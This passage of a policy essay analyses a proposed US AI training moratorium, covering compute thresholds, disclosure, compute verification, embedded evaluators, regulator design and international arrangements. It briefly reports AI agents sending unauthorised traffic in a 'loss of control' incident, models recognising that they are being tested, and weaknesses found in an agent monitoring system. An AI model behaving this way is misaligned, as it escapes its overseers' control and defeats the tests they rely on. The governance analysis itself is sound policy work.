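This calculation assumes that the leader's model doesn't improve, and that the follower starts with equally good methods, spends the full 10²⁵ operations on each new model and can use every later improvement. It also assumes that methods keep advancing at the same rate even though nobody is allowed to try them in larger runs. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, because renting 3,000 chips for the three months that a run of 10²⁵ operations takes would cost around $13 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, before salaries and experiments.

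Grok 4 is also well over a year old. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they are now about ten times as big, which adds one to two years to the wait. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the leader's run and the secretary's decisions about the threshold.

| Leader's last run | Limit for new models | Wait if methods improve threefold a year | Wait if methods improve sixfold a year |
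|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, fixed | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, halved each year | 9.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, fixed | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, fixed | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |

Followers that have already trained above the threshold would also be unable to improve on their current models for a while. If the latest model a company sells took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a new one within the limit would be worse for the first 18 months at a threefold gain, or the first 11 months at a sixfold gain. The company couldn't fine-tune its old model in the meantime. Companies in this position would find it particularly hard to raise money.

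The pause might not last long enough for followers to catch up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules two and a half years later, in January 2013. If the AI department took as long and the threshold stayed fixed, a follower whose effective compute grew threefold a year would end the pause with about 31% of the Grok 4 run's effective compute. With sixfold growth a year, it would have 1.8 times as much as that run. The department could take longer still to be "fully staffed", since few agencies ever fill every post.

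The permanent ban could stop a follower before it caught up. Once its smaller model became good enough to help design a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, the model would have precursor characteristics and the company would have to give it up. The same rule would apply to the leader's model, but a company with billions in revenue can better afford to retrain or fight the case in court.

### Penalties and approval

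Tom's Guide says that company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly break certain parts of the law. HK01 reports that other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation, assets and legal existence. These penalties should deter even the richest developers, which might treat an ordinary fine as a cost of doing business.

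They would also make followers cautious near the threshold. A small company that wasn't sure how to count its operations might stay 20% below the threshold, which would add about two and a half months to its wait at a threefold annual gain. Clear counting rules would avoid most of this delay. The law should also specify what happens to a dissolved company's models and chips, because if the government auctioned them, the remaining leaders would probably be the highest bidders.

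After the pause, developers of advanced systems would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. These rules would apply at 10²⁵ operations and above, so they would cover many followers as well as the leaders. In their one-page summary and press release, the bill's sponsors don't mention takeovers, chip purchases, access to the leaders' models, a common date for the first approvals or help with compliance costs. The department might deal with the approvals in its rules, but takeovers could happen before it opens.

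The bill would probably entrench the leaders less than a simple ban on training, because it would stop them from improving the products they already sell. It would still let them keep their income, customers and possibly private use of their best models. Both versions of the bill lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors can change the text when they reintroduce it. Extending the pause to in-house AI research and barring the leaders from buying developers that trail them would help competition without reducing safety much.

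Changing the threshold would help followers more, but it would be riskier. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would cut their wait by more than half. But if methods improved sixfold a year, a permitted run after two and a half years would have about 18 times the effective compute of the leader's old run, unless the secretary lowered the limit in time.

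## What would have to be disclosed, and to whom?

Several rules that would limit the leaders' advantage depend on facts only the leaders know. Outsiders can't see how many operations were used to train a closed model, or whether a company's researchers are using an unreleased model to design its successor. A moratorium law would have to make developers disclose these facts. But the same facts could help a thief, or a project secretly breaking the rules, so it matters who receives them.

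| Information | A regulator | The public | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute use | Can see whether a run broke the limit; little harm if the figures stay secret | Can see who is pulling ahead; thieves learn where the chips are | Can see that others have stopped; could also coordinate their spending |
| Safety evidence | Can tell a repair from an upgrade; must guard what it holds | Can test a company's claims; attackers learn a model's weaknesses | Can fix the same faults; may learn how to build a dangerous capability |
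| Who holds which powers | Knows whom to question | Can see who overrode a warning; named staff may come under pressure | Learn little of commercial value |
| Technical methods | Can adjust the compute threshold; a leak would do great damage | Independent researchers can use them; nobody can take them back | Can catch up; so can projects outside the pause |

A regulator could keep a developer's figures confidential and tell rivals only that the developer has complied. That would reassure rivals enough to keep to the pause themselves, without the exchanges of spending and release plans that can break antitrust law.

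Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping compute and training information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason during a moratorium, because the law already shields a leader from new competitors.

Developers can give different audiences different versions of their safety evidence. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a risk report and an internal review of it, and let METR interview key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but this is still better than relying on a company's account of its own model.

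The timing of disclosure matters too. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The test found several new weaknesses. Other developers could use such results to check their own systems, but attackers could use them too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix such weaknesses before assessors publish them. That seems reasonable if the delay has a fixed limit.

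### Checking compute

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for PauseAI, compare compute checks to taxation, where employers withhold tax in advance and auditors check the accounts later. Their system would start with a registry of advanced chips and their owners. Sellers would check who their customers were, and each transfer would be recorded. Inspectors could then compare the chips in a data centre with the registry.

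Counting chips shows only what a data centre could do. At the speeds used earlier, 30,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about ten days. A leader that still serves customers during the pause has a good reason to run that many chips, so an inspector also has to find out what the chips are being used for.

Usage logs and the traffic between chips both help distinguish training a model from serving customers. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question. Regulators could therefore require hardware that connects chips at high speed only within small groups, which would let developers keep serving customers but obstruct large training runs. This would become less effective as developers learned to train over slower connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest chips that are limited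 to a set number of operations, or that stop working unless someone renews their licence.

Hardware attestation would provide some of the evidence. Each chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a record of the program it ran and the number of operations it performed. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the model. The developer could also save copies of the model at intervals during training, so that the inspector could repeat a randomly chosen stretch and see whether the results match. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 3,000 chips about a day. But the developer controls the building and may be able to tamper with the chips. An accurate record of one run also doesn't rule out a second run on unregistered chips.

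Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready, especially those that involve hardware changes. A pause that began next year would have to rely mostly on records, logs and inspectors.

Compute reports would also help the regulator set the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. Researchers often have to guess how much compute was used for closed models. If the regulator received the compute and test results for every new model, including models well below the threshold, it could estimate much more accurately how fast methods improve. It could publish the average rate of improvement without identifying any company.

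### Why research is harder to observe

A better training method may consist of an idea and a few pages of code. A company could test it with 10²² operations, a thousandth of a limit of 10²⁵ operations. That would take about three days on 100 chips. Universities and many ordinary businesses have that much computing power, and the experiment looks like any other work from outside the building. An employee who resigns can also take the idea to another company without copying a file.

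Gundlach's team found that some methods show their full value only in large training runs, so inspectors have a better chance of noticing when a company tries to scale one up. But the method already exists by then, and its inventors may be waiting for the pause to end.

People inside a company can see more than outsiders can. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models because Anthropic had given it internal data. A similar team could ask researchers what they are working on, read their results and notice if an unreleased model is doing forbidden research. But a company running a secret project won't invite evaluators in, so this method works best on companies that already intend to obey the law.

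### Who can say no?

Outsiders could learn how a company makes decisions without learning its technical secrets. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each frontier laboratory publish its decision records, who holds each power, two numbers and its stopping line.

A decision record would name the people who supplied the evidence, objected beforehand and made the decision. It would also show whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and the outcome would be added later. The public would see a summary, including the name of anyone who overrode a warning. An outside supervisor would see the full record, and only the supervisor would learn the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely. In a moratorium, the regulator could use the record to find someone to question if a "repair" to a model looked like an upgrade.

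A second document, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call a governance map, would show who can stop a training run, a release or a group of AI agents, and who can override that decision. The laboratory would also have to say whether anyone had ever used or tested these powers.

The first number is the time it takes to build a model, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review of it, with the scope set in advance.

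Suppose a developer takes four months to build each model and starts the next as soon as the last is finished. One team reviews the models in order, taking six months for each. The review ends six months after completion for the first model, eight months for the second and ten for the third. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this growing backlog of unresolved questions "review debt". They warn that neither the build time nor the review time measures safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

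The stopping line is a rule, announced in advance, about which checks a laboratory must complete before the next step. At first the laboratory would only publish the rule and admit when it crossed the line. The first company to adopt a binding stop would fall behind its competitors, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave the binding stop to a contract that takes effect once enough laboratories have signed.

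They think one laboratory can publish all this alone because the disclosures reveal how the company governs itself, not what its models can do, and don't require the company to slow down. This is mostly convincing, but the building time has some commercial value. If a rival knew the company had used about 100,000 chips, learning that training had taken 90 days would let it estimate that the run used roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The rival could also guess when the next model was due. Delaying publication for a few months would reduce the problem.

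The numbers would also be easy to manipulate at first, since each laboratory would do its own timing until an outside supervisor took over. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. For a moratorium, the time to check may be the more useful number, because lawmakers could use it to estimate how long companies would wait for approval to resume.

### Embedded evaluators

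In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The model may recognise that it is being tested, and the worst failures may happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Evaluators who tested only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

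Anthropic has given METR much of what it promised. Since October, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary, and the table compares two of the agreements with METR's at Anthropic. Its sources include Infobae, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

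| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to risk staff, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models and records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
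| Publication | Anthropic can't veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions; employees' statements need its confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| May explain the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. It said it expects to deepen the arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, thinks the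 company is quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

For a moratorium, what the assessments cover matters more than whether they fulfil that promise. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, yet checking compliance would be an evaluator's main task during a pause. Transluce's terms would also prevent it from publishing its findings about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, and a leader's hidden advantage would lie in such models. The unredacted report does go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a law could require that the regulator get a copy too.

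Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, asks who selects the evaluators. At present the companies do. This makes experts worry about the evaluators' independence, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report on NDTV. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says OpenAI often also approves the individual members of the evaluation team and can choose which of its staff they speak to. A company has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets, but a regulator could assign the evaluators and let the company object only on grounds of security or a conflict of interest.

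Payment creates a similar problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the laboratories pay into a common fund under an independent body, so that none could stop paying an evaluator it disliked.

There are also few qualified evaluators, so one group may end up with several rivals' secrets. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material (METR, 2026). It has still had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held every leading developer's training methods would be a much more attractive target.

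### What the law already requires

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois has an audit law, and an audit can check whether a company has done what it promised in its published framework.

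The European Union comes closest to the compute reporting that a pause would need. Developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations, and must keep technical records, including training compute, that regulators can demand. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say the EU's code of practice also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. They say evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

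Ramos describes a federal executive order that asks companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. She thinks the government would need far more expertise to assess a model that quickly. The White House Accord also commits companies to outside assessment, but it is voluntary.

These requirements govern how a company reports and manages risks but don't limit how much compute it may use, so a company could meet all of them and still start a larger training run. A moratorium would also need compute reports from trailing developers with little revenue, whom the main duties in California and New York don't cover.

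### Should leaders have to share their methods?

Sharing methods would narrow the leaders' advantage more than any other disclosure, but it could also shorten how long a pause is effective. At Carlsmith's rate, a leader whose methods are three times as efficient as everyone else's is about 13 months ahead, and publishing those methods would save both followers and a secret project that time. A secret project with 1% of the leader's compute would need about 66 months to match the leader's old model using ordinary methods, but only 53 using the leader's.

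If methods improve sixfold a year, publication saves followers and anyone evading the pause only about seven months, because they would soon have found something as good themselves. Secrecy therefore protects a pause most when progress is slow, which is also when followers most need help.

A regulator could remove part of this conflict by lowering the compute threshold at the moment the leader shares its method. If the method triples efficiency and the threshold falls to a third of its previous level, followers can train models exactly as capable as before, and the leader can no longer legally train better ones. But the regulator would have to measure the efficiency gain correctly, and a secret project would use the method and ignore the lower threshold.

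Giving the method only to approved followers would reduce the danger, though every additional recipient could leak it. If each company had a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in three years would be about 17% with three companies and 45% with ten. The actual risk is unknown, and spies would probably target the company with the weakest security.

It would make sense to start by disclosing methods for detecting faults in a model or monitoring its behaviour. Many of these help followers meet the safety standard without helping anyone train more cheaply. The regulator could hold back efficiency methods until the pause ends, then release them shortly before the first new training runs. Followers would restart on more equal terms, and a secret project would have less time to use what it learned.

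### When nobody can act on the information

Publicity alone puts some pressure on developers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Customers and investors may also leave a company after a bad report. But lawsuits take years, and customers may care more about a model's usefulness than about how its developer trained it.

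Even a company with full access to the facts can be slow to understand them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but that the company recognised its wider significance only after an audit in July. They also cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. Its Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

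Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no laboratory that has described anyone outside the company who can stop it. An evaluator might discover a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in its first week and report it the same day. The run would take a little over three months on 30,000 chips, so if nobody had the authority to stop it, the developer could finish the model while others argued about the report.

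## Who should decide when a pause starts and ends?

If an evaluator finds a forbidden training run, somebody outside the company needs the power to stop it. Somebody also has to decide when training can resume, and that power can entrench a developer even if the law treats every company alike. An official could help one company without rejecting its rivals, by approving it after four months and asking the others for more tests until they have waited ten. The extra six months would be longer than the roughly four months that separated the ten best models in late 2025.

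The power to start a pause raises a similar problem. An official who chooses the date can wait until a favoured company has finished a training run, then stop everyone just before its closest rival finishes.

Favouritism would be hard to prove because nobody has settled how safe a model must be. Aviation regulators can compare a new aircraft with decades of crash records, but an AI regulator would have to judge an argument about a model that doesn't exist yet, and two honest experts could easily disagree about that argument.

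### A regulator that builds no AI

Carlsmith would like AI regulation within a country to work like American regulation of aircraft and medicines, where the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration don't make the products they regulate. Before each potentially dangerous step, a developer would submit its safety case to a government body that takes no part in the AI race. Going ahead without that body's approval would be illegal. The companies could otherwise compete as before, without merging or showing each other their methods.

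The main attraction of an outside regulator is that the people who judge a model don't control it. A regulator with its own AI project would have a reason to hold everyone else back. Carlsmith isn't especially worried about giving a national government the power to halt or allow AI development, since governments already have that power over many other technologies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system could grow out of existing rules. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for each run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator could also block a model's release until independent tests showed that it was acceptably safe. Belfield suggests that governments deny large numbers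 of advanced chips to developers that refuse to take part. Withholding chips would make the rules easier to enforce, but would also let a biased regulator damage a company's whole business rather than delay a single model.

Aviation is only a partly reassuring example. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, though the cost of designing one probably explains this better than the cost of certifying it. The FAA also let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff to do it all. Two 737 MAXs crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to hire enough experts, because the companies it supervises pay so much more.

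### Should the industry run it?

AI companies already have the experts. Demis Hassabis, who stepped down this year as chief executive of Google DeepMind, has been working with a team on a body that would set safety standards for the industry. Ramos describes this body as a public-private partnership and expects Amodei's common standards to come from a similar organisation, run by the companies.

She objects that the companies would have too much influence over how the body is organised, financed and run. She argues that companies that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. This is a critic's description of the body, and a partnership could in principle give public members most of the votes. But her objection is strong if the body also approves restarts, because the leaders would then decide whether a follower may build a model that competes with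 theirs. They could reject it on safety grounds that outsiders would find hard to check.

An industry body could still help write technical standards, because engineers from the companies know which tests a model can cheat on and how long a proper test takes. A government regulator could adopt the body's standards, change them where they favour the leading developers, and make the approval decisions itself.

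Ramos would like the government to call for the pause, because people would trust that more than a pause the industry arranged. This assumes that people trust the government. In the United States, where the president has rejected both a slowdown and most AI regulation, many people who want a pause probably don't trust him to run one.

### Safeguards against capture and abuse

Bank regulators have long supervised companies that are richer and better informed than they are. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies their experience to the AI systems that developers use internally. To prevent regulatory capture, he recommends a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, public disclosure of private meetings, rule-making panels with members from several interest groups, and technical experts on the regulator's staff.

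Some of these measures conflict. A researcher who leaves a laboratory for the regulator gives up a large salary, and a two-year ban on going back could discourage the people the regulator needs. Paying them more would help. The ban could also be shorter for junior staff, who don't decide which company restarts first.

On a mixed panel, leading developers, followers and business customers could each describe how a rule would affect them. Mehta would let laboratory staff join the expert groups that respond to safety reports, but would rotate the membership and require members to step aside when they have a conflict of interest. A panel that approves restarts would need stricter rules, because every developer has a stake in whether a competitor restarts. It would be better if no developer voted.

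A government can abuse a regulator even if industry hasn't captured it. Mehta warns that an official could use safety reports to spy on companies, force them to help the intelligence services, or punish a laboratory that has fallen out of political favour. A law could forbid the regulator to use the reports for anything but safety, keep model parameters out of them, and let companies appeal to a court. Mehta also wants an oversight board with seats for laboratories and civil society. He considers abuse a serious limitation of any central regulator, including the one he proposes.

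The Sanders-Casar bill would give many of these powers to the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. American presidents can dismiss cabinet secretaries, so a president who wanted to help one developer would need to pressure only one person. Dividing the work would make this harder. A safety agency could judge the models, while a competition authority checked whether followers were waiting longer than leaders for decisions on similar applications. The competition authority should be able to demand a faster decision, but not to approve a model that the safety agency considers dangerous.

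Banking rules also limit regulators' discretion without abolishing it. When regulators decide how much extra capital banks must hold during a lending boom, they look at a standard figure, the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. They can depart from this guide, but they must explain why in public. Mehta proposes a similar index for the speed of AI progress. A regulator that approves restarts could likewise publish a score for each safety case. If it approved a leader and refused a follower with the same score, it would have to give a reason that the follower could challenge in court.

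Companies would train their models to do well on whatever tests produced the score. Mehta considers this gaming the most important way his system could fail, and recommends standard scoring rules and outside audits. The score would make unequal treatment easier to see, but it couldn't replace the regulator's judgement about safety.

### What a sunset clause changes

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Mehta recommends one for the regulator's powers, so that a government that inherits them has to ask the legislature to renew them. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, transparency and several independent oversight bodies as protections against abuse of an international pause.

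In the United States, a sunset clause mainly changes who benefits from deadlock. A moratorium without one stays in force until opponents repeal it, which requires a bill passed by both chambers of Congress and signed by the president, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. If the law has a sunset clause, the moratorium expires unless its supporters clear the same hurdles to extend it. A president who disliked the pause could then end it by vetoing an extension that Congress had passed, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override.

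Legislators can also renew a law out of habit or fear. When Congress expanded surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, it set many of them to expire in 2005. It made most of these permanent in 2006 and kept renewing others until they lapsed in 2020. A renewal vote is a better test of the pause if legislators first receive an independent report on what safety researchers have achieved and how the market has changed. If three of five followers had closed since the pause began, for example, legislators could extend the pause but change the rules that had hurt followers.

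The pause and the regulator need different end dates. If a three-year moratorium and the regulator's powers expired on the same day, developers could start their largest training runs the next day without anyone's approval. The regulator should probably last several years longer than the pause, with its own renewal vote.

### Buterin's all-or-nothing switch

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposes a switch that couldn't favour any developer. He would start with legal liability for the harm that AI causes. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the switch, which could cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

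Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would build a small trusted component into every new AI chip meant for industrial use. The chip would keep running only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies. Buterin doesn't name the bodies, but at least one would have no military ties.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each body might sign a message meaning "chips may run in week 14". The message wouldn't mention any particular chip or owner, so the same three signatures would work on every chip. If a body signed for Anthropic's chips, Anthropic's competitors could use the same signature. Buterin suggests that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so that nobody could pass them to a favoured company in secret.

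Ordinary approval is dangerous for competition because the approver can choose who runs. Under this design, the three bodies can only allow or stop everyone at once, so lobbying them for an exemption would be pointless. Buterin also wants to bind armed forces, which safety laws usually exempt and which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. A government could still order chips without the component, so he would rely on random inspections to catch this.

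Buterin also argues that the switch would do developers little harm until an emergency. It would not apply to ordinary laptops, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage governments from extending it to them. He says it would also treat countries equally, unlike export controls, which assume that one side is trustworthy and the other isn't.

But a switch that can't make exceptions would also shut off useful services. A hospital that used AI to read scans would lose that service unless it ran on exempt hardware. The safety researchers who are supposed to use the pause would lose access too, including any who rely on AI systems for much of their work. They would have to share the remaining 1% to 10% of the world's computing power with every other user.

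A pause wouldn't hurt the companies equally either. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would lose up to $134 billion in revenue over two years. A small company behind the leaders would lose much less but might run out of money within months. Treating every chip equally also does nothing about unequal ownership of chips.

Existing chips would be a bigger problem at first, because they lack the component. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, chips made before the rule would still make up an eighth of the stock after three years. That is more than Buterin wants to leave running, and the leading companies and large cloud providers would own many of those older chips. Using the switch too early would therefore favour the leaders, unless owners had to modify their old chips or shut them down.

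Accidents are another risk, because any one missing signature stops the chips. Suppose each body has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in a given week because of a cyberattack, a strike or a technical fault. The chance of an accidental shutdown within a year would be about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that chance to less than 0.02%, but then one body could no longer stop AI on its own. The bodies could instead sign four weeks in advance, which would give them time to fix a fault but delay a real pause by up to four weeks.

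Buterin calls liability and the hardware switch stopgaps with holes. He thinks laptops will probably be able to do what today's supercomputers can in about five years. At the rate of progress Carlsmith uses, better methods would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about 27 months, which is close to Buterin's limit of one or two years. His switch is better suited to an emergency stop than to a long moratorium in which some work has to continue.

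### When the judges are rivals too

A national regulator can be neutral between two companies, but no world government has authority over the United States and China, and neither would trust an international body's staff with its secrets. Carlsmith also considers what happens if the two countries want to resume development anyway.

Each country would also suspect the other of running a secret project on hidden chips. If the methods in a safety case leaked, every approval could help the secret projects and shorten the time the pause could hold them back. Carlsmith sees strong pressure towards arrangements that don't need a neutral judge, but each concentrates power or gives up something else of value.

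| Arrangement | Who judges the next step | Likely effect on companies | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | Nobody, until the halt ends | Their order stays much as it was | No agreed way to resume |
| Shared secrets | The countries together | Followers catch up in methods | Secret projects learn the methods too |
| Single joint project | The project, perhaps with an outside monitor | Partners gain, and others depend on them | One organisation controls the frontier |
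| Enforcement by one power | That power | Its own companies keep their lead | Abuse of power, or war |

Sharing secrets would entrench the leading companies least, because they would lose their advantage in methods. The leading country would find it hard to accept for the same reason. It would give a rival the designs behind one of its most important military assets, and it couldn't take them back if the agreement collapsed.

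If one power enforces the pause, it doesn't have to show its designs to anyone. It can forbid other countries to train new models and decide for itself when its own companies may continue. This avoids leaks, but the enforcer can't claim to be neutral. Carlsmith is particularly worried about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain overwhelming military superiority and then imposes the rules.

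He leaves room for better solutions, such as AI systems that check a safety case without revealing its contents. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes building mechanisms into AI chips to check compliance with an international agreement while keeping the details private. The designs would be open source so that every country could examine them, and the mechanisms would have to withstand tampering, even by governments. Such a chip could show that a training run stayed below a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but it couldn't assess an argument that a model won't deceive its users, so somebody would still have to judge the hardest cases.

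### What MIRI's agreement leaves open

MIRI's treaty proposal largely avoids the problem of secret designs. Carlsmith describes it as aimed purely at halting further progress, in a scenario where the United States and China both join willingly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that current training methods don't produce AI agents that people could trust with the power to take over. If that is right, no design could be approved yet, so developers would have no reason to show theirs to anyone.

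The agreement is therefore consistent with Carlsmith's argument. It is simpler because it postpones the decision to resume. Barnett and Scher would end a halt only when the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue safely, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their plan. Someone would eventually have to decide whether the field had reached that point. By then the countries might have less to hide, because their frontier methods would be years old, but any secret improvements would be as sensitive as today's.

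Even a complete halt would need some exceptions. Safety researchers might ask for more chips, and an independent panel could check whether their experiment required them. If most requests involved small experiments on existing models, the panel would see fewer valuable secrets than a body that approved new frontier models. But the largest and most useful experiments would still expose valuable secrets to the panel.

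Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting dictatorship or similar lock-in no higher under a halt than under today's light regulation, and highest under a US government project that races for global dominance. Both authors favour a halt, and they based the ratings on their own analysis rather than measurement. Still, they make a fair point that the risk of concentrated power exists even without a pause.

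### From four projects to one

Belfield proposes deliberately concentrating frontier development in a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. His plan isn't a moratorium, but work could resume this way after one. The partners would build one large computing cluster, train a frontier model as a pilot project, and move on to bigger ones if it went well. Other companies' projects could join later. Chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, but the plan wouldn't ban anyone from training a frontier model.

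Once the partnership had finished with a generation of chips, others could buy them. Belfield expects a new generation every year or two, so companies outside the partnership would always be about that far behind. They could train smaller models or build products on the partnership's model. An independent company could overtake the partnership only by using better methods on older chips.

Belfield accepts that his plan would take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", which would concentrate power further, reduce the variety of approaches and add bureaucracy. He argues that rising costs are already limiting frontier training to a handful of companies. In 2024 he expected a single training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and he thought a group of democracies would be a more legitimate owner of such a project than one company or one government.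 He says his plan would be much less attractive if better methods meant developers no longer needed huge computing clusters.

Since then, the leads have stayed short, and many developers have matched older frontier models with far less computing power. That weakens the claim that the market will shrink to a few large companies anyway. But the largest models have continued to get more expensive, so Belfield could still be right about them.

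Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. He reasons, for example, that the United States would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with AI if it had to persuade its allies first. China would still have good reason to feel threatened, because the plan would deny it the most advanced chips and exclude it from the project.

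The partnership would also lose the main advantage of the aviation model, because the same organisation would want to do a training run and decide whether it was safe. Belfield suggests that a separate international agency could monitor the partnership, as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear plants. That would help if the agency could stop a run, but if it could only report a problem, the partnership would still decide whether its own runs were safe.

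Belfield considers three ways for the partners to vote: unanimity, one vote per country, and votes that partly depend on how much each country pays. He thinks all three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He considers it more likely that the United States would decide and only consult the others. They could still complain or leave. Leaving would be a serious threat from the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies the project needs for its chips, but not from most other members.

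### How many vetoes?

Giving several bodies a say makes it harder for one company or government to control a pause. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue for dividing authority over AI among many institutions that check one another, much as a federal constitution does. They limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, so it is more useful for designing a domestic regulator than an agreement between the United States and China.

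Too many vetoes can also block decisions that nearly everyone should want. Suppose each body correctly approves a safe restart 80% of the time and wrongly approves a dangerous one 10% of the time. If the bodies make their mistakes independently, the voting rule affects the results as follows.

| Votes needed to approve a restart | Chance of approving a safe restart | Chance of approving a dangerous restart |
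|---|---|---|
| A single body | 80% | 10% |
| All of three | 51% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 27% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |

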